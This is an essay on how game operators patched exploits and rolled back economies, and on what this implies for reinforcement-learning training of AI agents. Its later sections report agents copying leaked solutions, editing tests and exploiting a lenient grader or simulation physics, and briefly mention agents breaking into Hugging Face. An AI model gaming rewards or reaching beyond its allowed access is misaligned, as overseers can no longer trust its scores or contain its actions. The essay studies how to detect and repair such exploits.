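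Gold sellers in New World were creating new characters and passing their money to other accounts. Amazon stopped characters below level 10 and accounts less than 72 hours old from trading with other players. The game's code enforced this rule, so staff didn't have to catch anyone breaking it. A seller could still wait three days and reach level 10, so the rule made the business slower and more expensive but did not end it.

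### Corrupted Blood

Blizzard had to repair a fault in World of Warcraft whose effects the game had already saved. On 13 September 2005, it opened a new area called Zul'Gurub. The final enemy there, Hakkar, infected players with Corrupted Blood, which did steady damage and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the infection to stay in Zul'Gurub, but its designers forgot about pets, the companions that fight beside some players. If a player dismissed an infected pet during the fight, the game stored the pet with its infection. When the player summoned the pet again in a city, everyone nearby could catch the infection.

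Weak characters died within seconds. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards also caught the disease, but they were too strong to die of it and kept infecting players. Some players spread it on purpose.

Staff tried to keep infected players out of uninfected areas. In *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) say this quarantine failed because the disease was highly contagious, because staff could not seal off part of the world, and probably because players resisted. They estimate that in a crowded city one case could cause about 100 others in an hour. Players could also travel instantly to distant cities.

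Blizzard then announced that it would restart all its servers from 17 September with a fix to stop Corrupted Blood from existing outside Zul'Gurub. It soon admitted that the fix had not worked, according to notices that readers quoted under ringbarer's *World of Warcraft is Infectious* (2005), a post on the technology site Slashdot. The engineers could search every pet on every server for the infection, or add what one of them called "really hacky code" to check each pet when its owner summoned it. PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague* reports that Blizzard took nearly a month to solve the problem completely, by making pets immune.

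Accounts differ on what ended the outbreak. Lofgren and Fefferman write that it stopped when Blizzard reset the servers and removed the effect. GamesRadar's *There was just a panic* credits several hard resets and the repair to pets. heise online's *20 years ago* says that many sources mention a hard reset but none explain it in detail. Restarting the servers alone probably couldn't have ended the outbreak, because one infected pet in storage could start it again.

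Blizzard might have avoided the outbreak by looking for the same fault elsewhere after an earlier incident. Another enemy, Baron Geddon, could turn a player or a pet into a bomb. Players dismissed affected pets before they exploded and summoned them again in crowded cities. According to the Slashdot readers, Blizzard responded by making pets immune to that one effect. Dismissed pets could still carry other effects out of a fight, including Corrupted Blood.

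### New World's trading shutdown

Switching off a feature can create a new exploit. In November 2021, New World players were duplicating coins and items by trading with each other. Amazon switched off every way to transfer wealth between players, including direct trades, payments into the treasuries of companies (organised groups of players) and the trading post where players sold goods.

While transfers were off, players found a new way to duplicate coins. A company that governs a town can use its treasury to pay for town upgrades. During the shutdown, these upgrades failed and the game added their price to the treasury instead of deducting it, according to PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit*. A company with 10,000 coins that tried ten times to buy a 2,000-coin upgrade would have had 30,000 coins afterward. The game may have been refunding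 payments it had never taken.

Many players did this by accident. One pressed the button about ten times because it didn't seem to work, then worried about punishment for the "fake gold". Another wrote that they were "nervous to take 2 steps in the game" without checking the forums first.

After about a day, Amazon fixed both faults and turned trading back on. It permanently banned players who had exploited the original bug. For the upgrade bug, it said it would remove the duplicated coins from every company, including those that had triggered the bug by accident, and act against companies that had "egregiously exploited" it. It also promised to compensate companies that had fallen behind on town maintenance or taxes because of the shutdown. Treating the removal of coins separately from punishment is a good approach, because a company that triggered the bug by accident loses only coins it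 should never have had.

SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours* argued that Amazon should have taken the whole game offline. That would have stopped all play for a day, but it would also have prevented the second exploit, because nobody could have bought an upgrade. A partial shutdown is reasonable only if the operator has tested how the rest of the environment behaves without the disabled feature.

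Inven Global's *New World takes its entire economy offline again* reports that Amazon suspended all transfers of wealth a second time in mid-November because players could duplicate furniture. Dot Esports had written that the first patch should prevent the upgrade bug from returning if the trading post closed again.

### Diablo III and the decision not to roll back

Blizzard's role-playing game Diablo III had one auction house where players paid in gold and another where they paid in real money. In May 2013, patch 1.0.8 raised the size of a stack of gold on the real-money auction house from 1 million to 10 million, so 600 stacks now contained 6 billion gold instead of 600 million.

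According to Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug*, the game took 1.7 billion gold from a player who offered 6 billion for sale, but returned the full 6 billion if the player cancelled. Each cancellation therefore created about 4.3 billion gold. Part of the code apparently stored the amount as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, so 6 billion became about 1.7 billion. Popular streamers demonstrated the trick to their viewers.

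Blizzard closed the auction houses in the Americas, suspended gold trading, and locked the accounts of suspected exploiters and of people holding gold or items for them. It had a fix running in all regions by the end of the day, but the auction houses stayed closed much longer while staff audited every transaction. On the Thursday, two days after the patch, Blizzard said they would remain closed for at least another 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours*.

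Some players asked Blizzard to roll the game back to its state before the patch, but Blizzard refused. In a statement reposted as PureDiablo's *Blizzard's Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*, John Hight, the game's production director, said that only 415 players had used the exploit for personal gain, partly because it took billions of gold to start. He said a rollback would have closed the servers for a long time and erased everyone's progress since the patch.

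Blizzard banned or individually rolled back the accounts involved, depending on what each had done. By the time of Hight's statement, it had recovered more than 85 per cent of the excess gold. It also audited its code for similar faults.

Another reason for the decision, according to Tom's Hardware, was that Blizzard wanted to identify the people who had duplicated gold. An operator who saves the current state and the logs before rolling back can still try to identify exploiters afterward.

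### When a rollback is worth the cost

Suppose an exploit has run for 12 hours in a game with 200,000 players. Undoing those 12 hours erases 2.4 million player-hours if everyone played throughout, or 600,000 if they played for three hours on average.

Now suppose the operator knows that 2,000 accounts used the exploit, and that checking an account and removing its gains takes half an hour. The work takes 1,000 staff-hours, or a week for 25 people. If 1 per cent of those accounts are innocent and each wrongly loses 100 hours of progress, innocent players lose 2,000 hours in total. In this case, removing the gains from known accounts is clearly better than a rollback.

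Resale can reverse that answer. If the exploiters' goods have reached another 40,000 accounts, the same 25 people need 21 weeks to check them all. Honest buyers also lose whatever they paid. If each buyer loses goods that took 20 hours to earn, the total is 800,000 player-hours. That is less than 2.4 million, but more than the 600,000 that a rollback would erase if people played for three hours on average.

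| | No resale | Resale to 40,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to check | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Time for 25 staff | 1 week | 21 weeks |
| Play lost by honest users if staff remove the goods | 2,000 hours | About 802,000 hours |
| Play lost in a rollback | 600,000 to 2.4 million hours | 600,000 to 2.4 million hours |

Another option is to let honest buyers keep what they bought and take the proceeds from the sellers, which is roughly what Blizzard did. Honest players lose almost nothing, but some of the duplicated wealth stays in the economy. This works best when the exploiters created only a small share of the total wealth.

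The longer an operator waits, the more play a rollback erases, and goods from the exploit reach more accounts as players sell them. Closing the market stops these sales and gives staff time to trace the goods. If the market has to stay open, the operator needs to decide quickly. A rollback is not an option for an exploit as old as EVE Online's starbase bug, because it would erase years of play.

When players sell exploited goods for real money, a rollback takes the goods away from the buyer but leaves the seller with the cash. Blizzard ran the real-money auction house, so it was able to intercept the exploiters' takings. It promised to give them to a children's charity, along with its own fees.

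Rolling back individual accounts can also duplicate items. If an exploiter gives a sword to a friend and the operator restores only the exploiter's account, both players end up with the sword. A badly timed server crash can also duplicate items. In *A Message Regarding Bug Abuse* (2021), Jagex, which runs the game RuneScape, reported acting against accounts that someone had used to crash game worlds in order to duplicate wealth and sell it for real money.

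### Removing leaked solutions from AI training

Rolling back agents in training mainly loses computing time, since no human players lose their progress. But if the operator rolls back without repairing the cause, the agents will probably learn the exploit again.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired a cause of this kind. They trained language models on programming, command-line and office tasks, including a set called CodeWorld in which an agent had to add features to a software project. In an early run, agents copied an existing solution in 12.33 per cent of CodeWorld sessions. These sessions made up 42.84 per cent of those that earned any reward, so much of the training signal came from copying.

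Agents found the solutions in build folders, archived packages and package manager caches. In a separate set of bug-fixing tasks, they looked up the repair in the project's version history. Models also copied solutions in two benchmarks, so their scores there would have been too high.

The researchers removed the revealing history, the build folders, the installed copies of each project and the duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals, so agents couldn't raise their scores by editing the tests. These repairs correct the mechanism, whereas telling agents not to look for solutions would only have forbidden the behaviour. Removing one source isn't enough if others remain, as the Avalon-M1 team found when its agents turned from the project history to GitHub.

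### Returning to a checkpoint

Zhang and colleagues returned to earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) three times because of a different fault, in the grading of office tasks. The language model that helped grade these tasks was too lenient with agents that used their tools incorrectly. At step 93, one session earned full marks even though the system had rejected 90 badly formed commands in 144 turns. Two steps later, every office session in the batch contained rejected commands.

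The researchers tightened the grading so that only successful tool calls counted towards completing a task. They also added a new restriction at each restart:

| Training failed at | Restarted from | New restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Each badly formed command costs 0.1 points | Performance fell again by step 146 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Sessions have half the text budget and at most 50 turns, down from 150 | Rewards collapsed again at step 187 |
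| Step 187 | Step 170 | The first badly formed command ends the session with no reward | Training stayed stable to step 270 |

The first two restrictions mostly changed numbers, and training failed again after each. The third removed any chance of earning reward after a badly formed command. It worked, but the earlier restrictions were still in place, so the results don't show whether it would have been enough alone.

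The three restarts discarded 60 steps in total (27, 16 and 17), or about 15,000 sessions at 256 sessions per step. This is a small loss, but keeping it small depends on having a recent checkpoint. An operator should also look for the first session in which the exploit earned reward, because the model may have been learning it long before the scores collapsed. If so, a checkpoint from just before the collapse may already use the exploit.

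### Discarding sessions or correcting scores

If the operator catches the exploit before the model has learned from it, the model doesn't need to be rolled back. Staff can discard the affected sessions or correct their scores. The choice matters because of how the training algorithm uses rewards. Zhang and colleagues' method has the model attempt each task eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. Training then makes attempts that score above that average more likely in future and those that score below it less likely.

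Suppose one of the eight attempts succeeds honestly, three copy a leaked solution and four fail. Successes earn 1 point and failures earn 0. The table gives the difference between each attempt's reward and the average of the others.

| Treatment of the three copies | Honest success | Each copy | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | +0.57 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| Discard the copies | +1.00 | No effect | −0.25 |
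| Change the copies' scores to 0 | +1.00 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

If the operator does nothing, training encourages copying as strongly as honest work. Discarding the copies removes that encouragement, while correcting their scores to zero discourages copying. Correcting the scores therefore seems better when staff are sure which sessions are copies. However, it gives copies that escape detection an advantage over those that don't, so training may favour agents that hide their copying. Discarding is safer when the detector makes many mistakes, because an honest solution wrongly flagged as a copy then has no effect on training instead of counting against honest work.

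For a benchmark, where the model isn't learning, correcting the scores is usually enough. In 1,000 sessions at CodeWorld's rates, agents would copy about 123 times. If every copy earned a reward, about 288 sessions would be rewarded, 165 of them without copying. Correcting for the copies would lower the success rate from about 29 per cent to about 16 per cent. The operator can make this correction only if the logs record how each agent got its answer.

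Records of which tasks the model has solved may also need correcting. Maco-RL's training system sorts many of its tasks by whether the model has ever solved them, and a task that leaves the unsolved group never returns to it. If an agent's first success came from copying, the system would keep classifying the task as one the model can sometimes solve, even after the leak was gone. Returning the model to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't correct this unless the operator also restored the task records.

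### What an operator can't undo

Staff can often trace duplicated gold in a game economy and subtract it from a balance. Developers can't correct a trained model this way, because each training step combines many sessions into one change to the model's parameters, and later steps build on that change. They can't tell from the logs how much to subtract for one copied solution. Going back to a clean checkpoint removes the exploit's influence but also removes everything useful the model learned afterwards.

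Training further in the repaired environment keeps the useful learning. The agents can no longer get reward from that leak, but they may still habitually look for others before trying the task. Zarov and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit coding tasks later misbehaved in other ways. That is a reason to go back to the earlier checkpoint instead when the exploit has earned a lot of reward.

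A game rollback restores players' items and currency, but the players still remember how the exploit worked and will try it again if the repair fails. An AI agent restored from a checkpoint saved before it learned the exploit won't remember it. However, the agent can learn it again from notes written before the rollback, or if the operator trains it on text that describes the exploit. Staff therefore need to find and remove shared notes, saved transcripts and any training data that the affected model produced. They also need to check any other models trained on that data.

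Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse what agents have done outside the environment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, deleting the agents could not have made the information they saw private again. If a company has released a model that learned an exploit, it can withdraw the model from its own service but can't recall downloaded copies.

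## What players did after patches

Comparing how many players used an exploit before and after a patch can make the patch look more effective than it was, because some players would have stopped anyway and others have only switched to another way of exploiting the game.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

Operators tend to patch a strategy when it is most popular. Its use may then fall even if the patch does nothing, because players get bored with it or find a counter. To measure the patch's effect, the operator needs a control group of similar players who did not get the patch.

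Suppose an operator patches a strategy on half of a game's servers and compares them with the other half:

| | Matches using the strategy before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched servers | 40% | 5% | −35 points |
| Unpatched servers | 38% | 30% | −8 points |

Use of the strategy also fell by 8 points on the unpatched servers, so the patch accounts for about 27 of the 35 points lost on the patched ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that use on the patched servers would have fallen by the same 8 points without the patch. Nobody can observe that directly, but the operator can check whether use rose and fell together on both sets of servers in the weeks before the patch.

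The method is safest when both groups start at about the same level. If use on the unpatched servers had fallen from 10 to 8 per cent, we would subtract 2 points from the 35-point fall on the patched servers and attribute the other 33 to the patch. But a drop from 10 to 8 is a fall of a fifth, and the same proportional fall on the patched servers would have taken use from 40 to 32 per cent, leaving 27 points to attribute to the patch.

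The patch also must not affect the control group. If players who like the strategy move to the unpatched servers, they raise its use there and make the patch look more effective than it is. If these arrivals account for 3 of the 30 points, use among the original players fell by 11 points, and the patch's real effect is about 24 points.

Uneven patch rollouts sometimes create an accidental control group. In early 2025, China's LPL was the only major League of Legends competition using patch 25.4, according to ONE Esports' *LoL patch 25.5 notes preview*. The patch was meant to make a monster called Atakhan appear more often in its "Ruinous" form, which then appeared in about half of LPL matches. Riot Games could estimate the patch's effect by comparing the change in the LPL with the change in leagues still on the older version. When everyone gets a patch at once, the operator can look for something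 the patch should not affect, such as the EVE Online item whose price barely moved because it needed none of the exploited materials.

Even with a good control, the operator may be counting the wrong thing. Players can respond to a patch by stopping, using a variant, moving to another exploit, hiding or quitting. Suppose an operator follows 1,000 users of an exploit and finds this a month after the patch:

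| Response | Users | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | The old pattern continues |
| Stopping | 400 | Gains fall to an ordinary level |
| Using a variant | 250 | Gains stay high, through slightly different steps |
| Moving to another exploit | 150 | Gains stay high, from an unrelated source |
| Hiding | 50 | Gains move to other accounts |
| Quitting | 100 | The account goes silent, though its owner may have a new one |

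Use of the original exploit has fallen by 95 per cent since the patch, but half of the players who used it are still using some exploit. The operator can see this only by tracking the players and their gains as well as the original exploit.

### RuneScape's trade limit

RuneScape, an online role-playing game from Jagex, comes close to an experiment. Jagex restricted trade to stop real-money trading, lifted the restriction three years later, and then brought part of it back.

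By late 2007, most gold sellers were using new accounts because Jagex had banned their old ones, according to Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes*. Jagex then decided to stop them from delivering the coins they sold. A coin sale looks like a gift inside the game, so Jagex limited gifts. From January 2008, a player could gain or lose no more than 3,000 coins through uneven trades in any 15 minutes. At that rate, a seller would need about 35 days of continuous trading to deliver 10 million coins. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* announced a higher limit of up to 30,000 coins for paying members.

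Jagex expected sellers to look for other ways to hand over coins and tried to block those methods before the limit took effect. Sellers could have dropped coins for buyers to pick up, so the game hid valuable dropped items from other players. Sellers could also have lost duels on purpose or let buyers kill them in the Wilderness, an area where players fought each other for their possessions. Jagex limited duel stakes and removed fighting between players from the Wilderness, as Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011) describes.

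About a year later, RuneScape's co-founder Andrew Gower wrote in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced" and that bots and credit card fraud were at some of their lowest levels ever. Some trading had moved to other methods. One player asked about people who passed coins between accounts by trading junk items or through Bounty Hunter, one of the new fighting games. Gower was not worried about the junk trades but planned further changes to Bounty Hunter. He gave no figures, and he was judging a decision the company had already defended for a year.

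Honest players lost a lot under Jagex's trade limit. In a debate about a similar idea, Koster (2007) had argued in *Does trading suck?* that ending lopsided trades would require removing every way for players to help one another, including healing. Jagex did not go that far, and it added a system for helping others train their skills. But friends could no longer give each other large presents, and Gower admitted that the separate worlds where players could fight each other had come far too late. Jagex had said in advance, in *A Word About Our Updates*, that the limit would be tough on law-abiding players and would not gain the company any members. By 2009, a Jagex spokesman said the measures "really hurt us at the time", according to GamesRadar+'s *All that glitters*.

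In December 2010, Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and the old Wilderness. Its *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* (2010) warned that bringing them back would certainly make cheating a bigger problem. Worthplaying reports that more than 1.2 million people voted and over 91 per cent wanted free trade back. Former players could vote too, so the result doesn't show how many current players wanted it back.

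### Free trade and the return of the bots

Free trade returned to RuneScape in February 2011. By October, Jagex was telling players in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "the war is not going in our favour". Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that developers spent days on changes to break the bots, and bot makers got round each one within hours.

By Jagex's account, botting fell when the company limited trade and rose when it lifted the limit. This is better evidence that the limit reduced botting than a single before-and-after comparison, because a coincidence would have had to happen twice. The estimate is still rough, since bot makers may also have become more skilled in those three years.

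On 25 October 2011, Jagex released an update, code-named ClusterFlutterer, that it expected to stop 98 per cent of bots. According to Jagex figures listed in PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*, player activity soon fell by 60 per cent, and weekly new accounts from China and Korea dropped from 173,000 to 953. PC Gamer dates 1.5 million bans to the day of the update. However, Jagex's advance announcement, *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, had already reported more than 1.5 million recent bans, so the press may have attributed earlier bans to the update.

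A 60 per cent fall in activity could come from removing a much smaller share of accounts, because bots play for longer than people. Mark Gerhard, then Jagex's chief executive, wrote under the name Mod MMG that gold farmers typically ran 24 hours a day, while the average player spent about 2 hours in the game on a weekday. At those rates, bots could produce 60 per cent of the activity with only about 11 per cent of the accounts in use that day. The drop in accounts from China and Korea could partly be due to gold farmers hiding their locations. When Blizzard blocked foreign addresses from its American servers, gold farmers connected through proxy servers instead, GamesRadar+ reports.

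In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Mod MMG said that 95 per cent of bots vanished overnight after Jagex's RuneScape update, but their developers adapted and "within a year they were back up to their old volumes". Earlier accounts were more optimistic. In March 2012, Engadget wrote that people would always remember this as the year Jagex beat the bots. In Engadget's *Free for All* (2011), Daniel Clough, Jagex's vice president for RuneScape, said the company believed botting would not return in its current form. He also said that some former players had come back, though the update had caused lag for others.

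Jagex had also restored a narrower trade limit in November 2011. New free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins' worth of goods a day until they bought a membership, according to Gerhard's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*. Existing accounts kept free trade, so this limit restricted honest players much less than the 2008 one had. One new account would need 400 days to deliver 10 million coins, but 400 accounts could do it in a day. A per-account limit therefore does little against someone who can create accounts faster than the operator bans them.

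### Whether banned players come back

Gold sellers could easily replace banned accounts. Of the accounts Jagex banned around October 2011, about 1.35 million were free and 150,000 were paid, according to Engadget. The paid accounts had brought in $750,000 a month, or about $5 each month per account. A seller whose account was banned therefore lost the coins it held and, if it was a paid account, a few dollars.

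Mod MMG writes that before the 2011 update, about 200,000 suspect accounts entered the game every day and that Jagex took several weeks to ban each one. The number of such accounts in the game at any time is roughly

accounts present = new accounts per day × days before a ban

If bans took three weeks, about 4.2 million bots would be present at once, compared with 600,000 if bans took three days and bots arrived at the same rate. Faster bans could therefore reduce the number of bots by six sevenths even if no sellers gave up.

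Ban totals are a poor measure of success for the same reason. In Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game, Jagex banned 6.9 million accounts in 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt after new big money owners say bots* (2024), and 4.29 million in 2025, according to Jagex's *Player Support* (2025). Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again as Jagex bans 6.2 Million* (2026) reported that the 2026 total had already passed 6.2 million and that once-crowded farming areas were largely empty. Bans had risen since 2025 even though the problem had apparently shrunk. A total can go up because there are more bots, because staff catch them sooner, or because the same sellers keep coming back.

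Jagex's *DevBlog* says that bot numbers fall around the time of "bot busts", events at which players can watch the company act against bots. Some sellers may wait until the event is over, so a count taken that week could make the bans look more effective than they are.

To estimate how many banned people return, an operator could look for new accounts that share a payment card or device with a banned one. This would give a minimum, since people who expect another ban can change both. The operator would also need to compare the result with the return rate among players who left voluntarily, since some of them come back with new accounts too.

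Gold buyers have more to lose from a ban than sellers do. Jagex announced in its *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* that it had banned 2,300 buyers in a week, including one with more than 140 days of playing time on the account. A buyer like that can open a new account in minutes but can't quickly replace the character. Bans should therefore deter buyers more than sellers, if buyers know about them. Jagex wrote that many of the buyers had expected to get away with buying gold.

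Jagex later gave buyers a legal alternative. In September 2013, *An Important Message from Mod MMG* introduced Bonds, which players buy from the company for $5 and can trade to other players for coins. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reports that Bonds cut the wealth from gold farming by more than 80 per cent. Jagex had also introduced better bot detection that year, so Bonds may not account for the whole drop.

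Better detection also led to wrongful bans. On 27 September 2012, a fault in Jagex's new BotWatch system permanently banned thousands of innocent players, according to the RuneScape Wiki. An operator who counted those bans as caught bots would have concluded that the system was working unusually well that day.

### Overwatch's role lock

Overwatch is Blizzard's team shooting game. Its heroes have three roles: tanks absorb damage, supports heal, and damage heroes do most of the killing. Until 2019, a team of six could use any mix of roles. An amateur team called GOATS popularised a line-up of three tanks and three supports, which became hard to kill after Blizzard added a tough new support hero, Brigitte, in March 2018. Engadget's *Overwatch League's latest big change is great for viewers* (2019) reports that the line-up, also known as GOATS, came to dominate the professional Overwatch League.

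Blizzard first tried to weaken GOATS by adjusting heroes. A patch that changed nearly two thirds of them reached the league between the first two stages of the 2019 season. Bhatti (2019), in *Statistics show growing shift in Overwatch League meta after patch*, compares pick rates, which measure how often teams used each hero:

| | Stage 1 | First week of Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick rate of Lúcio, the most-used hero in Stage 1 | 94.1% | 62.4% |
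| Average pick rate of the five most-used heroes | 87.84% | 57.08% |

The five most-used heroes filled about 73 per cent of each team's six places before the patch and 48 per cent after it. The drop is large, but the comparison sets one week against a whole stage and has no control, and teams may just have been experimenting. The most popular heroes were still tanks and supports, and GOATS remained common. Players also developed variants of it, such as one built around the tank Winston instead of Reinhardt, according to GGRecon's *Has GOATS returned and should Summer Showdown be concerned?*.

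On 25 July 2019, Blizzard introduced a stronger measure for the season's fourth stage, a role lock that required each team to have two tanks, two damage heroes and two supports. Blizzard's *Introducing Role Queue* had announced the change. The lock made GOATS impossible, so its use was certain to fall to zero whether or not the game improved. Blizzard said it had worked on the change for more than a year and had not aimed it at any one strategy.

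Teams used all 30 heroes in the first week, but this count can overstate variety because a hero counts as used after a single appearance. If six heroes each filled 15 per cent of the places and the other 24 shared the remaining 10 per cent, all 30 would count as used, but the effective number of heroes would be only about 9.5.

Line-ups soon became less varied. Three weeks into the stage, Kotaku Australia described a new standard line-up built around the tanks Orisa and Roadhog and the damage heroes Mei and Reaper. Teams still varied it by map and were starting to use other damage heroes. But viewers were already complaining that the new line-up played like GOATS, because both teams grouped together, pushed forward and used their strongest abilities in a predictable order.

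The role lock also changed which teams won. Washington Justice had won 2 of its 21 matches under GOATS, but won 6 of 7 after the lock, partly because its best damage player could now play damage heroes. The Shanghai Dragons had won the Stage 3 title by beating GOATS teams with line-ups heavy in damage heroes, but won only 1 of 7 matches after the lock. The rule removed the strategy Shanghai had learned to beat, so its counter became much less useful.

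The main drawback for ordinary players was waiting for a match. Damage was the most popular role and tank the least, but every match now needed four players of each. If 16 people want to play tank, 48 damage and 36 support, there are enough tanks for only four matches, and 32 damage players have to wait. Adding more players in the same proportions would leave the same share of them waiting.

Blizzard's *Director's Take* on team sizes, written by game director Aaron Keller in July 2024, describes what the company tried next. Players who chose an unpopular role earned a pass to a shorter damage queue, which helped for several weeks before the effect faded. Rewards for playing tank did not reduce the demand for damage. Damage queues got slightly shorter, but partly because some damage players left for good, which an operator who looked only at waiting times would have counted as an improvement.

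Blizzard cut waiting times in October 2022 by removing one tank from each team. Each match in the example above would then need two tanks, four damage players and four supports, so the same 100 people could fill eight matches and only 16 damage players would have to wait. Keller still thinks the role lock solved many problems, including unbalanced teams and pressure on players to take roles they disliked. But Keller also writes that the lock made matches more alike and wonders whether a less rigid rule could work.

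Blizzard was still looking for one in July 2026. A later *Director's Take* announced a weekend test in which any one of a team's three damage players could switch to a tank during the match. It also reported that on an average day about 54 per cent of players played the unranked mode with locked roles, while 19 per cent played one with teams of six and free choice of roles. These groups overlap and the modes differ in team size, so the figures don't show how many people prefer locked roles.

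### Lane swapping in League of Legends

In League of Legends, two teams of five fight along three lanes. Each team usually sends one player to the top lane and two to the bottom. In a lane swap, a team sends its bottom pair to the top, where they outnumber a single opponent. Professional teams did this to protect characters who start weak and to destroy defensive turrets sooner, according to Sheep Esports' *After years of omnipresence, Riot Games is heavily nerfing lane swaps*.

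Earlier patches had not stopped lane swaps for good. In 2016, a post in DevTrackers' *Lane swap statistics before 6.15* predicted that the next patch would make them rare or end them. The post counted the swaps in several professional leagues and compared each team's win rate with and without them. An operator needs this kind of baseline, but the difference in win rates doesn't measure how much swapping helped. If teams swap mainly when they face a bad match-up, swapping could improve their chances and still have a lower win rate than standard play.

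In March 2025, Riot introduced patch 25.05 to make early lane swaps "non-viable" (Sacco, 2025, *LoL patch 25.05 to make early game lane swapping 'non-viable' in pro*). The game now detects when two players are in a lane meant for one and warns them to leave. If they stay, they take more damage from enemy turrets and earn less gold and experience (*LoL First Stand Picks and Bans*, 2025).

Riot had to keep adjusting the rule. According to designer notes copied in Tacter's *[Patch 15.5] LoL 25.S1.5 Patch Notes*, it removed several ways around the rule and extended the penalty in the middle lane to 3 minutes 30 seconds for an international tournament. Before the world championship later that year, patch 25.20 extended the detection period in the top lane from 3 minutes to 4. Enriquez (2025), in *Lane swaps and champ priority in Worlds 2025 on LoL patch 25.20*, thought even this would not deter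 swaps completely.

When a rule has a time limit, players have a reason to wait until it expires, as Sirlin warned about a ban on standing still for three minutes. Riot's extension of the limit suggests that some teams were doing this or that Riot feared they would. A later swap gives a team less time to benefit, so the patch may have reduced the advantage without ending the practice. To confirm that, Riot would need to count swaps by the minute they began, because a count of early swaps alone would miss teams that had only delayed them.

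Riot aimed the patch at professionals, but it affected other players too. Blix.gg (2025) warned that players could ruin a match by deliberately staying in the wrong lane to trigger the penalty. Others shared clips of the message "Lane Swap Detected! Please Leave The Area" appearing when they entered another part of the map, according to Know Your Meme's *League of Legends Anti-Lane Swap Mechanic Controversy*. Riot's designers added clearer warnings for innocent players and said they might relax the middle-lane penalty after the tournament so that it would not affect ordinary ranked matches too much.

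### Three readings of the record

Overwatch's patches made play more varied over short periods. The spring balance patch reduced the use of the top heroes, and the role lock brought rare ones back. But the variety after the role lock lasted only a few weeks, and Keller believes the rule made matches more alike in the long run. A patch can bring variety just by making old knowledge obsolete, until players settle on a new favourite. An operator who wants constant variety from patches would have to keep making them.

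Patches can reduce harm even when players move to other exploits, so the view some hold that patches only move the problem is too strong. The bots' return to RuneScape is good evidence for that view, and League of Legends offers some support. But RuneScape's 2008 limit seems to have suppressed real-money trading for three years, because the remaining routes could carry far less money. The harm depends on how much users gain from the next exploit. If a patch moves every user to an exploit worth a tenth as much, the harm falls by 90 per cent.

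Kotaku Australia raises a third possibility, that frequent patches leave players no time to find counters. Shanghai's victory is the best example, since it came one stage before the role lock made the counter pointless. But for months Blizzard had been weakening some GOATS heroes and strengthening damage heroes such as Reaper, so patches may have helped Shanghai win. No league continued without the role lock, so nobody knows whether other teams would have copied Shanghai or gone back to GOATS.

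In RuneScape, waiting for players to find a counter would not have helped, because honest players could do nothing in the game to stop gold sellers. Lane swapping is a less clear case. Opponents can respond to it, yet professional teams kept returning to it over many years.

The record probably makes patches look more successful than they are. Companies announce a patch when they release it and have little reason to write about one that failed. RuneScape's bot update got celebratory coverage within days. Mod MMG acknowledged only later that the bots had recovered, and in the same post reported that their numbers were lower than ever. An operator can reduce this bias by deciding before release what to measure and when, for instance after a week, three months and a year, and by publishing all the results.

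## What learning agents do after patches

Some players give up when a patch closes their exploit, but a training algorithm keeps moving towards whatever earns the most reward. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points by doing its task honestly, 100 through exploit A, 60 through exploit B and 12 through exploit C. Training will probably settle on A. If the operator then patches A, B still earns 50 points more than honest work, so training moves towards B. Honest work becomes the best option only after the operator has patched all three exploits.

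Each patch in this example also shrinks the incentive to cheat, from 90 points to 50, then to 2, then to nothing. Repeated patching can therefore succeed if there are few exploits and no patch creates new ones. But the operator can't see which exploits remain. While A yields 100 points, an agent has little reason to use B, so B may show up in the logs only after A is patched.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for finding them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this experiment among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers.

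In early versions, the world had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, using it to block the seekers' view. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the play area and adding a penalty for leaving it. The agents then began to play as the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls.

Both teams then found faults in the simulated physics. Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at an angle that forced them through the wall. The hiders' trick needed an outer wall, so the repair to the first exploit seems to have made it possible. Box surfing probably didn't depend on the repair, but it became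 worth learning once the hiders had good shelters.

Another story in the collection may not involve a response to a patch. Agents in a StarCraft II benchmark earned reward for damaging enemies, some of which had regenerating shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In other experiments, agents ran out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues write that the second exploit appeared after the first was fixed, but a researcher they quote says the second exploit occurred in the first experiments.

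Some simple repairs worked. A developer rewarded a Pokémon-playing agent for reaching screens it hadn't seen before, but the agent stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly new images. After the developer raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, the agent explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because they were surprising, so an operator can't use the collection to estimate how often repairs fail.

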